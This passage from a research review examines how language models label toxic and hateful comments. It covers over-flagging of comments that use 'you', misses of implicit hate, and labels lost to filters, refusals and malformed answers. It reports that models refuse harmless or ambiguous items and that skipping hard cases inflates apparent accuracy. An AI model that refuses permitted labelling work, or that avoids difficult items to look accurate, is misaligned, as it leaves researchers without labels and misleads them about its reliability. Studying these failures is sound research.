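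Yue then applied the rule to all 24,116 second-person comments in the 5% sample of news articles. Haiku's flag rate on non-toxic comments fell by 4.8 points with one word replaced, 8.7 with two, 13.0 with three, and 12.0 with four or more, so the effect stops growing after three. The 12.0-point drop is less than a third of the 39-point difference between comments with four or more second-person words and comments with none. The rest must come from other things that tend to accompany direct address, such as questions and accusations, which remain when the pronouns change.

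Across the whole sample, the edits reduced Haiku's false-positive rate from 18.8% to 15.8% and Sonnet's from 23.2% to 19.2%, so the pronouns account for about a sixth of each model's over-flagging. However, removing them before labelling would also make the models miss more real insults, because both use "you" to recognise them. The same edits lowered the share of toxic comments that Haiku caught from 65.0% to 60.7%.

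Removing "you" lowered Haiku's flag rate by 8.9 points for replies but only 2.9 for opening comments, although both groups averaged a little over two second-person words per comment. Yue's explanation is that the models are flagging direct address, since "you" deep in a thread usually means the person who wrote the previous comment. However, adding "you" had about the same effect in both places. Replies contain "you" more often than opening comments do, so this over-flagging can also distort trends within conversations.

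### Other models and other sites

When compared at the raters' flag rate, all seven models that Yue tested this way flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words, such as "you", between 3.3 and 5.1 times as often as those with none. The ratio was 5.1 for Haiku, 5.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.3 for Sonnet, 4.0 for OLMo-2, 3.6 for Gemma 3, and 3.3 for both Qwen2.5 and Granite. Haiku and Sonnet usually flag a lot of comments, but a low threshold alone does not explain their bias, because it remained at the raters' flag rate.

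A high ratio can still mean few extra flags if a model rarely flags anything. At the raters' flag rate, Qwen flags non-toxic comments with "you" only 4.0 percentage points more often than those without it. For Haiku's own labels, the difference is 16.3 points. Detoxify is the only classifier with a ratio close to the models', and the others have ratios of 2.4 or less.

The bias also appears outside news comments. Yue tested Haiku on comments from Gab, Wikipedia talk pages and two collections of Reddit threads, asking whether each comment contained what that dataset's raters had looked for, such as hate speech. Among comments where the raters had found none, Haiku flagged those with "you" 2.9 to 7.8 points more often than those without it. The difference was largest on Wikipedia, where the question was about personal attacks. When Haiku rated comments from the same sites for toxicity instead,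 the difference grew to between 11 and 28 points. Some of those extra flags may be correct, because a comment can be rude without being hateful, but rewriting "you" still lowered Haiku's flag rate by 3.7 to 8.1 points.

Conversations between people and chatbots were an exception. Haiku flagged safe messages in them about equally often with and without "you", although it flagged messages with three or more second-person words more often than messages with none. A single "you" may have made no difference because the word is ordinary in a two-way chat, where more than half of the safe messages at every point in the conversation address the other party.

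### Offensive words and imagined scenes

An older explanation for over-flagging is that models react to offensive words even when a comment is harmless. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on models released in 2023 and 2024. Those models are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the tests are still useful.

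The researchers collected benign comments, which raters had not labelled toxic, offensive or hateful, from three datasets. They used GPT-4o-mini to split the comments by whether they contained an offensive term, such as a swear word, slur or insult, because it worked better than matching against a list of bad words. In a sample of 30,000 benign Civil Comments posts, 1,381 contained an offensive term.

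GPT-4o then judged the comments in two ways, once with a yes-or-no question and once with a toxicity rating from 1 to 5. It flagged benign comments more often if they contained offensive terms. All eleven models that the researchers tested on Civil Comments also had a higher false-positive rate when such terms were present. But comments without offensive terms were far more numerous, and they made up roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives under both kinds of question. A filter that corrected for offensive terms would therefore leave much of the over-flagging in place.

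To find out what else was involved, Wang and colleagues first asked the models to explain their false positives. The answers were mostly stock phrases about belittling or mocking someone. They then tried an indirect method with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B:

1. They collected up to 5,000 benign comments that each model had flagged. All were shorter than ten words and contained no offensive terms.
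2. They asked the same model who was most likely to have written each comment, and in what situation.
3. They extracted 17 recurring topics from these imagined scenarios and added eight general ones concerning race, gender and politics.
4. They measured how much closer each scenario was to a topic than the original comment had been, using a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning.

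For a given topic, the calculation in the last step is:

relevance gap = similarity of topic and scenario − similarity of topic and comment

A positive gap means that the model added the topic when it imagined the scene. For each topic, the researchers subtracted the share of negative gaps from the share of positive ones. They repeated this for benign comments that the model had correctly left unflagged and compared the results. Without this comparison, they might have mistaken a topic that the model adds to every scene for one connected with its errors.

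All three models added more debate, conspiracy and politics to the imaginary scenes they generated for comments they had over-flagged than to those for comments they had labelled correctly. The differences for race and gender were smaller. GPT-4 Turbo had some of the strongest political associations, even though it over-flagged fewer comments overall.

Each model wrote these scenes after labelling the comments, in answer to a separate question, so they do not record how it reached its labels. Wang and colleagues treat them only as evidence of what a model associates with a comment. The over-flagged comments may also have been more argumentative, which would naturally suggest a political setting.

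The researchers therefore added a topic to the comments directly. They took 5,000 benign comments and put a short introduction before each one, saying that someone had made the comment in a discussion about a given topic. Compared with a neutral introduction, the false-positive rate changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Topic in the introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
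|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | +0.26 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Democrats | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
| Republicans | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.06 |

The comments differed only in topic, so topic affects the label. But the largest change is 1.2 points, far too small to explain why models flag so many harmless comments.

In newer work, Yue found that the everyday, inoffensive word "you" has a much larger effect than the topic introductions, although the models and comments were different. Several examples in the older study fit this finding. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged "Yes you are," and one of the stock explanations was for "Can you read?", but Wang and colleagues did not test pronouns. Wang and colleagues also found that larger models tended to over-flag less than smaller ones of the same kind. This doesn't hold for the two current Anthropic models, as Sonnet over-flags more than Haiku.

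### Border control in German TikTok comments

Current models also over-flag some political topics. Hakimi and colleagues grouped their German TikTok comments into 22 topics and compared how often raters and models called the comments in each group anti-immigrant. Besides GPT-5.2, they tested Qwen3.5, a large open-weight model. They also tried GPT-5.2 with one broad question in place of the two separate ones, and Qwen3.5 with its reasoning turned off. The widest gap was on border control:

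| Labeller | Border-control comments labelled anti-immigrant | All 5,000 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 33% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 78% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5, with reasoning | 88% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5, without reasoning | 96% | 39% |

Splitting the question brought GPT-5.2 close to the raters on several other topics, including welfare, but not on this one. Many of the over-flagged comments criticised politicians or past decisions rather than immigrants. One read, in translation, "This border was protected before too." Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the models react to border vocabulary combined with a negative tone, whatever the writer's position. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by editing the comments.

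Some of the disagreements may also come from the guidelines that the raters and models shared, which list demands for stricter borders among the signs of a negative portrayal of immigrants. A model that applied the list literally would flag a comment that called for stricter borders even if it showed no hostility towards anyone. This would not explain the flags on comments that made no such demand.

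The evidence is also thin. Only 51 of the comments that people labelled were about border control, and only 13 of those had more than one rater. On those 13, the raters agreed barely more than they would have by chance. Border control accounts for only about 3% of all disagreements between the raters and the models. GPT-5.2 made more errors on another topic, where its gap with the raters was smaller. It labelled 39% of the 218 comments about Angela Merkel's party and the events of 2015 as anti-immigrant, while the raters labelled 18% that way. That is a surplus of about 45 labels, compared with about 25 for border control.

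### Strictness, cues, context or training?

Strictness explains much of how often the models over-flag. When Yue held Haiku to the raters' flag rate, its false-positive rate fell to 5.2%, slightly below a single rater's 6.5%. But strictness doesn't explain which comments the models over-flag. The comments that Haiku still over-flagged were even more skewed towards "you" than before. A person who became stricter would also probably start with borderline comments, whereas Haiku flags many that no rater objected to. Researchers can't easily make Haiku less strict using the raters' four options, either. If only "very toxic" counts as a flag, Haiku flags 0.9% of comments and catches just 6% of the toxic ones.

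Surface cues have the best experimental support, because changing a pronoun changes the labels in both directions. The evidence for offensive words is weaker. Comments that contain them get more false positives, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether removing the words also removed the flags. Offensive words are also too rare to explain most over-flagging on news sites. They appear in only 4.6% of the benign Civil Comments posts in that study's sample, so even if Haiku flagged every one of those posts, they would make up at most about a quarter of the posts it over-flags.

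Showing the preceding comment sharply reduced the number of toxic labels from human raters, but it raised Haiku's false-positive rate on replies from about 19% to 27.5%. Missing context therefore does not seem to explain Haiku's false positives. The rate was higher still where both comments contained "you", reaching 50% for replies five or more levels down. Rewriting the pronouns in both comments lowered that figure only to 41%, so Haiku was also responding to something else in these exchanges.

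Models may still imagine a context that isn't there. The topic introductions show that a suggested setting can change a label, though only slightly. Some evidence also comes from the expert who relabelled 120 of the TikTok comments for Hakimi and colleagues. The expert disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29 of them, and in 26 of those cases Qwen3.5 had called the comment anti-immigrant and the expert had not. Recurring reasons in the expert's notes included that the model had assumed, without support in the text, that a vague comment was about immigrants, and that it had treated criticism of immigration policy as hostility towards immigrants. However, nobody has tested whether an imagined context causes these errors.

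Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid offensive output, is often suspected of making models too cautious. Wang and colleagues suggest it as a possible cause, along with an uneven mix of topics in the training text, but they did not test either idea. A direct test would give the same comments and question to a model before and after its safety training. A similar bias can arise without such training. Detoxify, a classifier trained on people's labels of Wikipedia comments, has never had a chatbot's safety training, yet its ratio for "you" is almost the same as Qwen2.5's. Safety training could still partly explain why Haiku and Sonnet add so many more flags to comments with "you" than Detoxify does.

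## What do models miss that people flag?

A model can flag many harmless comments and still miss toxic ones, as Claude Haiku 5.5 does on news comments. On some other material, models flag far fewer comments than people do, so a study that relied on their labels would underreport abuse.

### Fallback labels in Bengali comments

One of the largest shortfalls appears in Bengali comments that Pramanik and colleagues collected from six social media platforms. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled each comment's topic and sentiment, and whether it was hateful or sarcastic. People labelled 500 of the comments using the same scheme:

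| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Sentiment "Neutral" | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Topic "Other" | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |

The guidelines included fallback labels for comments that were highly ambiguous or lacked context: "Other" for topic, "Neutral" for sentiment, and "No" for hate and sarcasm. Pramanik and colleagues blame this rule for the shortfall. In their account, people use background knowledge to work out what an unclear comment means, while models assign the fallback label, so the rarer labels almost disappear, an effect the researchers call label collapse.

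The counts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are consistent with this explanation, but Claude's are only partly consistent with it. Claude chose "Neutral" and "Other" much less often than people did, and it labelled 231 comments negative, compared with 90 for people. It still found only 26 hateful comments, so a general preference for fallback labels can't explain why it missed so much hate.

The fallback rule may not explain the other models' results either, since people had the same rule and found 46 hateful comments. The models' prompt also included an instruction to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate, and it supplied the comments in a single file instead of one at a time. Pramanik and colleagues did not run the models without the fallback rule, so they can't separate its effect from the other possible causes.

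The study's headline figure, that models missed 79.9% of the hateful comments, also needs correcting. It would mean that each model flagged an average of 9.25 comments, compared with the 46 that people flagged. The counts in the table average 14, which would make the shortfall 32 out of 46, or 69.6%. Both calculations subtract one total from another, which works only if people also flagged every comment that a model flagged. If they did not, the models missed more. The table therefore gives only minimum miss rates of 43% for Claude, 76% for Gemini, 78% for Grok and 80% for ChatGPT.

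*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) also found models unreliable in Bengali. The study tested 17 older models on 5,000 comments with six possible labels. The models often confused the labels, and small changes to the prompt changed their answers. But the study scored them with F1 and kappa, which don't show whether the models tended to miss toxic comments or flag harmless ones.

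### Abuse in comments that support a correction

Users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, can attach fact-checking notes to other people's posts. For *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) collected readers' comments on these notes. Experienced users of the feature labelled whether each of 2,000 comments supported, questioned or opposed the note, and whether it was toxic, meaning that the commenter made a verbal attack, whichever side they took. They labelled 414 comments as toxic.

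Models most often missed toxic comments that supported a corrective note, such as those that endorsed the correction while abusing the person it corrected. Six models caught an average of 42.9% of these comments, compared with 60.8% of toxic comments that questioned a note and 65.5% of those that opposed one. The approving tone may make the abuse harder to detect, or supportive comments may contain milder insults, but Fan and colleagues did not test either explanation.

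Only 67 of the toxic comments supported a note, so the 42.9% could be off by up to about 12 percentage points either way by chance alone. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between supporting and opposing comments. But two smaller language classifiers that Fan and colleagues trained for the task did better on supporting comments, catching 53.5% of the toxic comments that supported a note and 42.6% of those that questioned one.

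The average also hides large differences between models. The newest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had an accuracy of 91.9% and an F1 score of 0.805 for the toxic label. Fan and colleagues do not give its results for supportive comments alone. Its overall error rates, and those of three other models, follow approximately from their accuracy and F1 scores:

| Model | Toxic comments missed | Non-toxic comments flagged | All comments flagged |
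|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19% | 5% | 21% |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 30% | 6% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 40% | 2% | 14% |
| Qwen3.6 | 71% | 1% | 7% |

People called 20.7% of the comments toxic. GPT-6 Astra flagged almost the same share, because it missed about 80 comments that people called toxic and flagged about 80 others that they didn't. Qwen3.6 flagged only a third as many comments as people did. The reasoning settings may explain part of this difference, since Fan and colleagues turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek but not in the other two models.

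### Implicit hate, euphemism and sarcasm

Some hateful posts are implicit: they contain no slur or open statement of hatred, and their meaning depends on a metaphor, sarcasm or a cultural reference. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) gives the example of a Persian tweet that ends "what colour rope do you prefer, you British-bred mullahs?" Offering someone a rope is a coded call for their hanging, but a reader who doesn't know this may see only an odd question.

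Three native speakers labelled 10,000 Persian tweets for the study. Bokaei and colleagues then trained a version of Llama 3 on most of these labels and tested it on the rest. The model caught 79.2% of the hateful tweets but only 3.7% of the implicitly hateful ones, and it labelled the rope tweet as non-hateful. Its overall score barely reflects this failure because only 7% of the hateful tweets in the dataset were implicit.

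GPT-5, which had no extra training for the task, may not have been any better than Llama 3 at catching implicit hate. Implicit hate made up 22% of the hate it missed, compared with 31% for Llama 3, which Bokaei and colleagues treat as a partial improvement. But GPT-5 caught only 68.2% of the hateful tweets, so it missed more explicit hate, which by itself lowers the implicit share. The implicit tweets it missed were about 7% of all the hateful tweets, which is roughly the total share that were implicit. GPT-5 also labelled some harmless metaphors hateful.

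People find implicit hate hard to label too. The Persian speakers' kappa was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful but 0.51 on whether it was implicitly hateful. They agreed least about cultural and historical references, mainly because some of them recognised allusions that others missed. The reference label for such a tweet therefore depends on how many of its raters recognise the allusion.

Recognising euphemisms requires similar knowledge. In *A comparison of human and ChatGPT classification performance*, Green, Shea and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, now an old model, to sort comments by how they objected to something online, such as with a physical threat or a personal attack. GPT-4 took "Let's go Brandon", a coded vulgar insult to Joe Biden, as support for someone named Brandon. Another commenter wrote that Thomas Jefferson had predicted a need for regular revolution, and added "I'm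 ready." People labelled this a physical threat, but GPT-4 answered that it did not directly threaten anyone.

Some of GPT-4's errors in that study would not count as misses if the task were only to decide whether a comment is toxic. For example, people labelled a string of clown and sheep emojis a personal attack, while GPT-4 labelled it an attack on what someone had written, so it detected the hostility but misidentified the target. Newer models may also recognise the euphemism "Let's go Brandon", which became widespread only in 2021, but people keep coining new ones.

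*Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) compared three models on comments from YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of abuse. The models missed some comments because of sarcasm or mock concern. Claude 3 Opus missed "Send this man back to Arkham", a reference to the asylum in the Batman stories, and GPT-4.1 missed "every time I see you in the hospital I smile".

A model can miss politely worded exclusion, even though recognising it requires no special knowledge. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of models on seven safety datasets, gives the example "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." The small open model OLMo-2-7B did not flag this sentence. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B did, so models can label such remarks correctly even though they contain no insult.

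These examples suggest that models rely too much on surface wording, which would also fit their over-flagging of comments with "you". The evidence is weaker for the misses, though, because none of these studies rewrote a coded insult in plain words to see whether the label changed. People also tend to disagree about implicit comments, so wording may not be the only reason models miss them.

### The trade between false alarms and misses

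If a model scores comments and flags those above a cut-off, raising the cut-off produces fewer false alarms but more misses. To see where different models fall on this trade, Hu gave them the same set of about 200 items from each dataset, roughly half of them harmful. The items include online comments, requests to chatbots and descriptions of immoral acts. These are the error rates for seven general models:

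| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |

Llama flagged almost everything, while OLMo missed more than half of the harmful items. But a model can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. GPT-5.4-mini missed roughly a third as many harmful items as OLMo at about the same false-alarm rate, so it was better at telling harmful items from harmless ones.

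Hu also tested four dedicated moderation models, often called guards, which developers train specifically to detect unsafe content. This comparison leaves out the dataset on immoral acts, which the guards are not meant to judge. The first row is the average for the six open models above, without GPT-5.4-mini:

| Labeller | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |
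| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |

All four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but Llama Guard and ShieldGemma missed many more harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were of content it was not built to detect. WildGuard and Aegis also missed fewer harmful items than the average general model, but each of these two had an advantage because its training data overlapped with one of the test datasets.

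Which error matters more depends on how common abuse is and what each mistake costs. Hu combines these in one formula:

cost = (1 − p) × false-alarm rate + p × c × miss rate

Here p is the share of harmful items and c is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. If 5% of items are harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo's weighted error is 0.12 and Qwen2.5-32B's is 0.18, so OLMo is the better choice despite its many misses. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, OLMo's weighted error rises to 0.36 and Qwen's only to 0.22.

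In Muminovic's YouTube comparison, earlier models showed the same trade-off between missing harmful comments and flagging harmless ones. Two people had labelled 1,334 of the 5,080 comments harmful. Claude 3 Opus flagged only 2.2% of the harmless comments but missed 28.0% of the harmful ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that matched the human label, was the highest at 92.0%. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed only 12.5% of the harmful comments but flagged 9.5% of the harmless ones, and its precision was 76.7%. GPT-4.1 fell between them on both errors.

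Claude 3 Opus flagged 22% fewer comments than people did, and Gemini flagged 14% more. Opus's flag rate looks much lower than that of Haiku, a later Anthropic model, on news comments. But the sites, raters and questions differed, so this does not show that Anthropic's models have become stricter.

### What decides the direction of error?

The share of toxic comments in a corpus affects whether a model flags too many or too few in total. Half of Hu's items were harmful, and GPT-5.4-mini flagged too few. With the same error rates, its false alarms would equal its misses in a corpus that was one-third toxic. It would flag about 15% of news comments, where raters judged 7.6% to be toxic. The share of toxic comments can't explain the Bengali shortfall, because fewer than one in ten of those comments were hateful and even a modest false-alarm rate would have pushed the models' totals above the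 human total.

The best experimental evidence shows that the letters assigned to the answer options can affect whether a model makes more false alarms or more misses. Hu normally used A for "flag" and B for "do not flag", then swapped the letters for four models on three datasets. The more common error changed in four of the twelve combinations. On descriptions of immoral acts, the swap raised the share of harmless items OLMo flagged from 3% to 73% and cut the share of harmful ones it missed from 80% to 2%. OLMo evidently favoured the letter B regardless of its meaning. Rewording the instructions changed the more common error in only one combination. But these were small, older models, and none of the three datasets consisted of online comments.

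Green and colleagues also found that GPT-4's labels changed substantially when they changed the form of the question. People found one tactic, attacking what someone had written, in 87 of 560 comments. When GPT-4 had to choose one of seven tactics for each comment, it chose this one 11 times and caught 7 of the 87. When it answered yes or no about this tactic alone, it answered yes for 372 comments, including 64 of the 87. The number of options may not be the only cause, because the first prompt included examples and the second asked for reasons. Some comments also contained more than one tactic, so a single choice was bound to miss some.

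What models miss also depends on the category they are asked to label and how it is defined. Zephyr missed far more of the offensive tweets than of the hateful ones, and a narrow definition can lead any model to flag fewer posts.

The evidence on language is only correlational. Three of the four models in the Bengali study flagged less than a quarter as many comments as people did, but in Persian, GPT-5 flagged almost exactly as many tweets as people did. In Chinese, GPT-6 Astra also matched the human total, while Qwen3.6 flagged far fewer of the same comments. A less widely used language therefore doesn't always lead to misses. The platforms, models and definitions also differed between the studies, and none translated the same comments into several languages to isolate the effect of language.

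Pramanik and colleagues suggest that safety training, which may also cause over-flagging, makes models reluctant to call a comment hateful, but they did not test this. Hu's results show that further training can change the balance of errors, but they do not show that safety training does. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 84.8% of harmless items and missed 7.7% of harmful ones, while a version with extra training in reasoning flagged 16.5% of harmless items and missed 20.8% of harmful ones. That version also reasoned before answering, so the extra training alone may not explain the whole change.

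Training a model on the labelling task can reduce both misses and false alarms. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, the smallest of their six models, on 20,000 labelled Weibo comments and tested it with the same prompt before and after. Their scores imply that its miss rate fell from about 52% to 36% and its false-alarm rate from about 13% to 10%. The model flagged about a fifth of the comments both times, so training improved its accuracy without making it much stricter or more lenient.

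## What happens to comments that get no usable label?

The error rates so far cover only comments that both a model and people labelled. Sometimes a model returns no usable label, and the researcher has to decide how to count the comment. This usually affects few comments, but it is more likely to affect hostile ones. In one study of memes, the decision changes the estimated prevalence of hate by about 30 percentage points.

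### How a model's label goes missing

A request can fail before the model receives it. Companies that host models often screen incoming text with a separate filter, which returns an error code instead of an answer if it blocks the request. In an example from *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), a filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked the question "How do I hunt down a human?" before OpenAI's o4-mini could respond. The researchers recorded this as a refusal but noted that the filter had caused it.

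Filters can also block harmless material. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test of puzzles hidden in stories, a filter stopped 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles it answered, so the puzzles were not too hard for it. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company, did not have this filtering problem, so a pilot with one model may not show how many labels another will lose.

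Researchers who put many comments into one request can lose the labels for all of them because of a single comment. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) sent models up to 1,024 encyclopedia summaries at a time. Two of the six providers rejected the largest sets without indicating which passage was at fault. With one provider, the researchers had to halve the set repeatedly and needed 105 requests to find the first triggers. That provider's filter also let the same text through twice and then blocked ten identical requests in a row.

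If the request does reach the model, the model may refuse to answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) sorts refusals to describe political figures by how researchers can detect them. Error messages appear in the request log. Canned refusals repeat the same wording in reply to different questions, so researchers can find them by counting identical answers. Refusals that the model writes vary in wording, so Noels and colleagues used a second model to find them.

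Searching the answers for stock refusal phrases takes less work. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 answers that such a search had flagged. Of these, 63 were real refusals, and the other four were substantive answers with the phrase in the middle. All 54 answers that began with the phrase were refusals. The check covered only flagged answers, so it doesn't show how many refusals the search missed.

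A model can also reach its token limit before it gives a label. Hakimi and colleagues let Qwen3.5 reason before labelling their TikTok comments, up to a limit of 16,384 tokens. It reached the limit without producing a valid answer on 136 of the 25,974 comments, while GPT-5.2 labelled every comment. If a model reasons longest about ambiguous comments, most of the comments it fails to label will be borderline cases.

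A model's answer may not match any of the options. Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes answered Yue's four-option question without giving a letter. Under a tight length limit, such as the five tokens Yue allowed Haiku, a model that opens with a sentence may be cut off before it gives the letter, so a refusal can be hard to tell from a long-winded answer. A script can also find a label that isn't there. If it takes the first standalone capital letter from A to D, it will read an answer that starts "A comment like this" as option A, "very toxic".

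Researchers can avoid most of these losses by reading the probabilities of the option letters instead of the written answer. Gemma 3 scored every comment in Yue's sample this way. Other researchers forbid refusals, as in *Who Speaks Matters* (2024), where the hate-speech prompt instructed the model not to use the phrase "I cannot". Both methods produce labels for comments that the model would otherwise have declined to label, but those labels may be poor. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had models infer race and gender from people's names, using four versions of the prompt. Every version that reduced refusals also reduced accuracy on the names that the models labelled.

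### What people leave unlabelled

People also skip items or find them impossible to judge, and researchers often remove such items before comparing labels. Hakimi and colleagues removed comments that were empty, contained only emojis or weren't in German. Yue kept empty posts in the Reddit and Gab corpora, including Reddit entries that consisted of a link or an image. A person who could see the image might find it abusive, but a model given only the text could not.

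Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, describe each step of this filtering for a collection of posts that combine text and an image. Annotators could mark a post as low quality, for instance because the image was blurred or the text made no sense, and the researchers then excluded it. If an annotator chose "not sure", another expert decided. These are the numbers of posts that the researchers removed:

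| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Posts left |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 364 | 8,438 |
| No majority among three annotators | 2,593 | 5,845 |
| Majority label differed from the intended meaning | 276 | 5,569 |

More than a third of the original 8,802 posts were removed, and agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.59 to 0.94. The 0.94 describes only posts that people could agree on. Because the collection leaves out the posts that annotators found too hard to label, a model will probably score higher on it than on unfiltered material.

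Civil Comments counts "hard to say" votes as "not toxic", which can change a comment's label. If one of four raters votes "toxic", one votes "not toxic" and two vote "hard to say", the comment is labelled non-toxic, but it would be labelled toxic if the "hard to say" votes were excluded.

### How often labels go missing

The share of items without a usable label ranges from zero to almost a third. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) found the second-lowest rate for a whole collection, after the TikTok study, when they used a model to label machine-written statements about social groups (*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*). Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) found the highest when they asked an older OpenAI model whether memes were hateful (*Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*).

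| Study | Material | Model | Items without a usable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakimi and colleagues | TikTok comments | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 25,974 |
| Hakimi and colleagues | TikTok comments | Qwen3.5 | 136 of 25,974 (0.5%) |
| Becker and colleagues | machine-written statements | GPT-5-mini | 124 of 16,524 (0.8%) |
| Sun and colleagues | posts with text and image | GPT-5 | 261 of 1,178 (22%) |
| Selvanayagam and Kurti | memes | GPT-4o mini | 154 of 497 (31%) |

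The last figure consists of 144 refusals and 10 answers that the researchers' program couldn't read. Both of the high rates involve images. However, Sun and colleagues gave the same posts to eight other models, and none refused more than 0.7% of them. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini refused none, so images alone don't explain the high rates.

Refusal rates also depend on the task. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite toxic posts politely, and the models refused between 3% and 32% of the time. These rates are a poor guide to how often models refuse to label comments, because rewriting requires a model to produce text based on the abuse. The researchers also counted a rewrite as a refusal if the model added a moral lecture.

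A model's refusal rate can change during a study. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text related to Israel, without any announcement from OpenAI. A researcher who used a model to label comments about Israel before and after such a change would lose more of the later comments to refusals.

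### Which comments are lost

GPT-5's refusals were far from random, so they skewed the sample as well as shrinking it. Sun and colleagues recorded whether each post as a whole was hateful, and by their counts 152 of the 261 refused posts were hateful (58%), compared with 39% of the whole test set. GPT-5 therefore refused a third of the hateful posts but only 15% of the others. Even if it had labelled every remaining post correctly, its labels would have put the share of hateful posts at 34% instead of 39%.

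The refusals seem to have depended more on offensive wording than on the meaning of the whole post. In 204 of the 261 refused posts, the text was hateful when read alone, but 90 of those posts were harmless when read with the image, for example because the writer was condemning the abuse. GPT-5's refusals fell from 261 to 77 when the researchers had it act out a trial with a prosecutor, a defender and a judge. Models wrote many of the captions for this collection, so the refusal rates may not apply to ordinary posts.

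Malformed answers can also be more common for hateful texts. Becker and colleagues had nine models write positive, neutral or negative statements about 34 social groups, then asked GPT-5-mini to label each text "hate", "non-hate" or, if the model had declined to write the statement, "not applicable". When GPT-5-mini gave any other answer, a researcher labelled the text by hand. Of the 124 texts that needed this, 70 were hateful, 45 were not, and 9 were not applicable. The hateful share was therefore 56%, compared with 31% of all 16,524 texts. Without the "not applicable" texts, the shares are 61% and 46%.

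Becker and colleagues do not say explicitly whether the 124 came from the full collection or from the 900 texts they labelled by hand as a check. The full collection is more likely, because the rule on malformed answers applied to all of it. If the 124 came from the 900, the model would also have failed on 14% of them, whereas it failed on only about 0.4% of the texts in an older collection. The comparison with 31% is reasonable either way, because the 900 were a random sample with 100 texts from each of the nine models.

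The 31% comes mostly from GPT-5-mini's own labels, which matched people's labels on 788 of the 900 texts (87.6%) in the check. The model labelled 58 non-hateful texts as hate and 19 hateful ones as non-hate, so the true share of hate was probably somewhat below 31%, which would make the malformed answers stand out even more. GPT-5-mini also labelled 33 texts "non-hate" that people had marked "not applicable", so a model can give a usable answer where people think that neither label fits.

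The evidence from news comments is weaker. Yue dropped a whole thread if Sonnet failed to give a letter for any comment in it, either with or without the preceding comment in view. Raters had voted 9% of the 2,275 comments in the 198 dropped threads toxic, compared with 7.5% of the remaining comments. Sonnet may have labelled most of the comments in the dropped threads without difficulty, so the 9% doesn't show how toxic the unlabelled comments were. Toxic comments also tend to cluster in threads, so part of the difference could be chance.

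Dropping these threads barely changes the prevalence, which would be about 7.6% with them included. But it removes long conversations more often than short ones, because each additional comment is another chance for an unusable answer. The dropped threads had 11.5 comments on average, and the remaining ones had 4.5. For a study of how conversations develop, the loss of long threads may matter more than the small difference in toxicity.

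Missing labels can also make a model look more accurate than it is. When Pipal and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of 17,998 voters from their names, it was right about 89.3% of those it labelled, the best score of any tool in the comparison. But it labelled only half of them. The researchers therefore multiplied its accuracy by its coverage, the share of names with a usable label:

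total accuracy = coverage × accuracy on labelled items = 0.505 × 0.893 = 0.451

A conventional classifier labelled every voter and got 78.5% of them right. On the half it was most confident about, it was right 94.1% of the time. Much of Haiku's apparent advantage therefore came from skipping difficult names. A model that refuses difficult comments could gain the same advantage in a test of toxicity labels.

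### What each way of counting assumes

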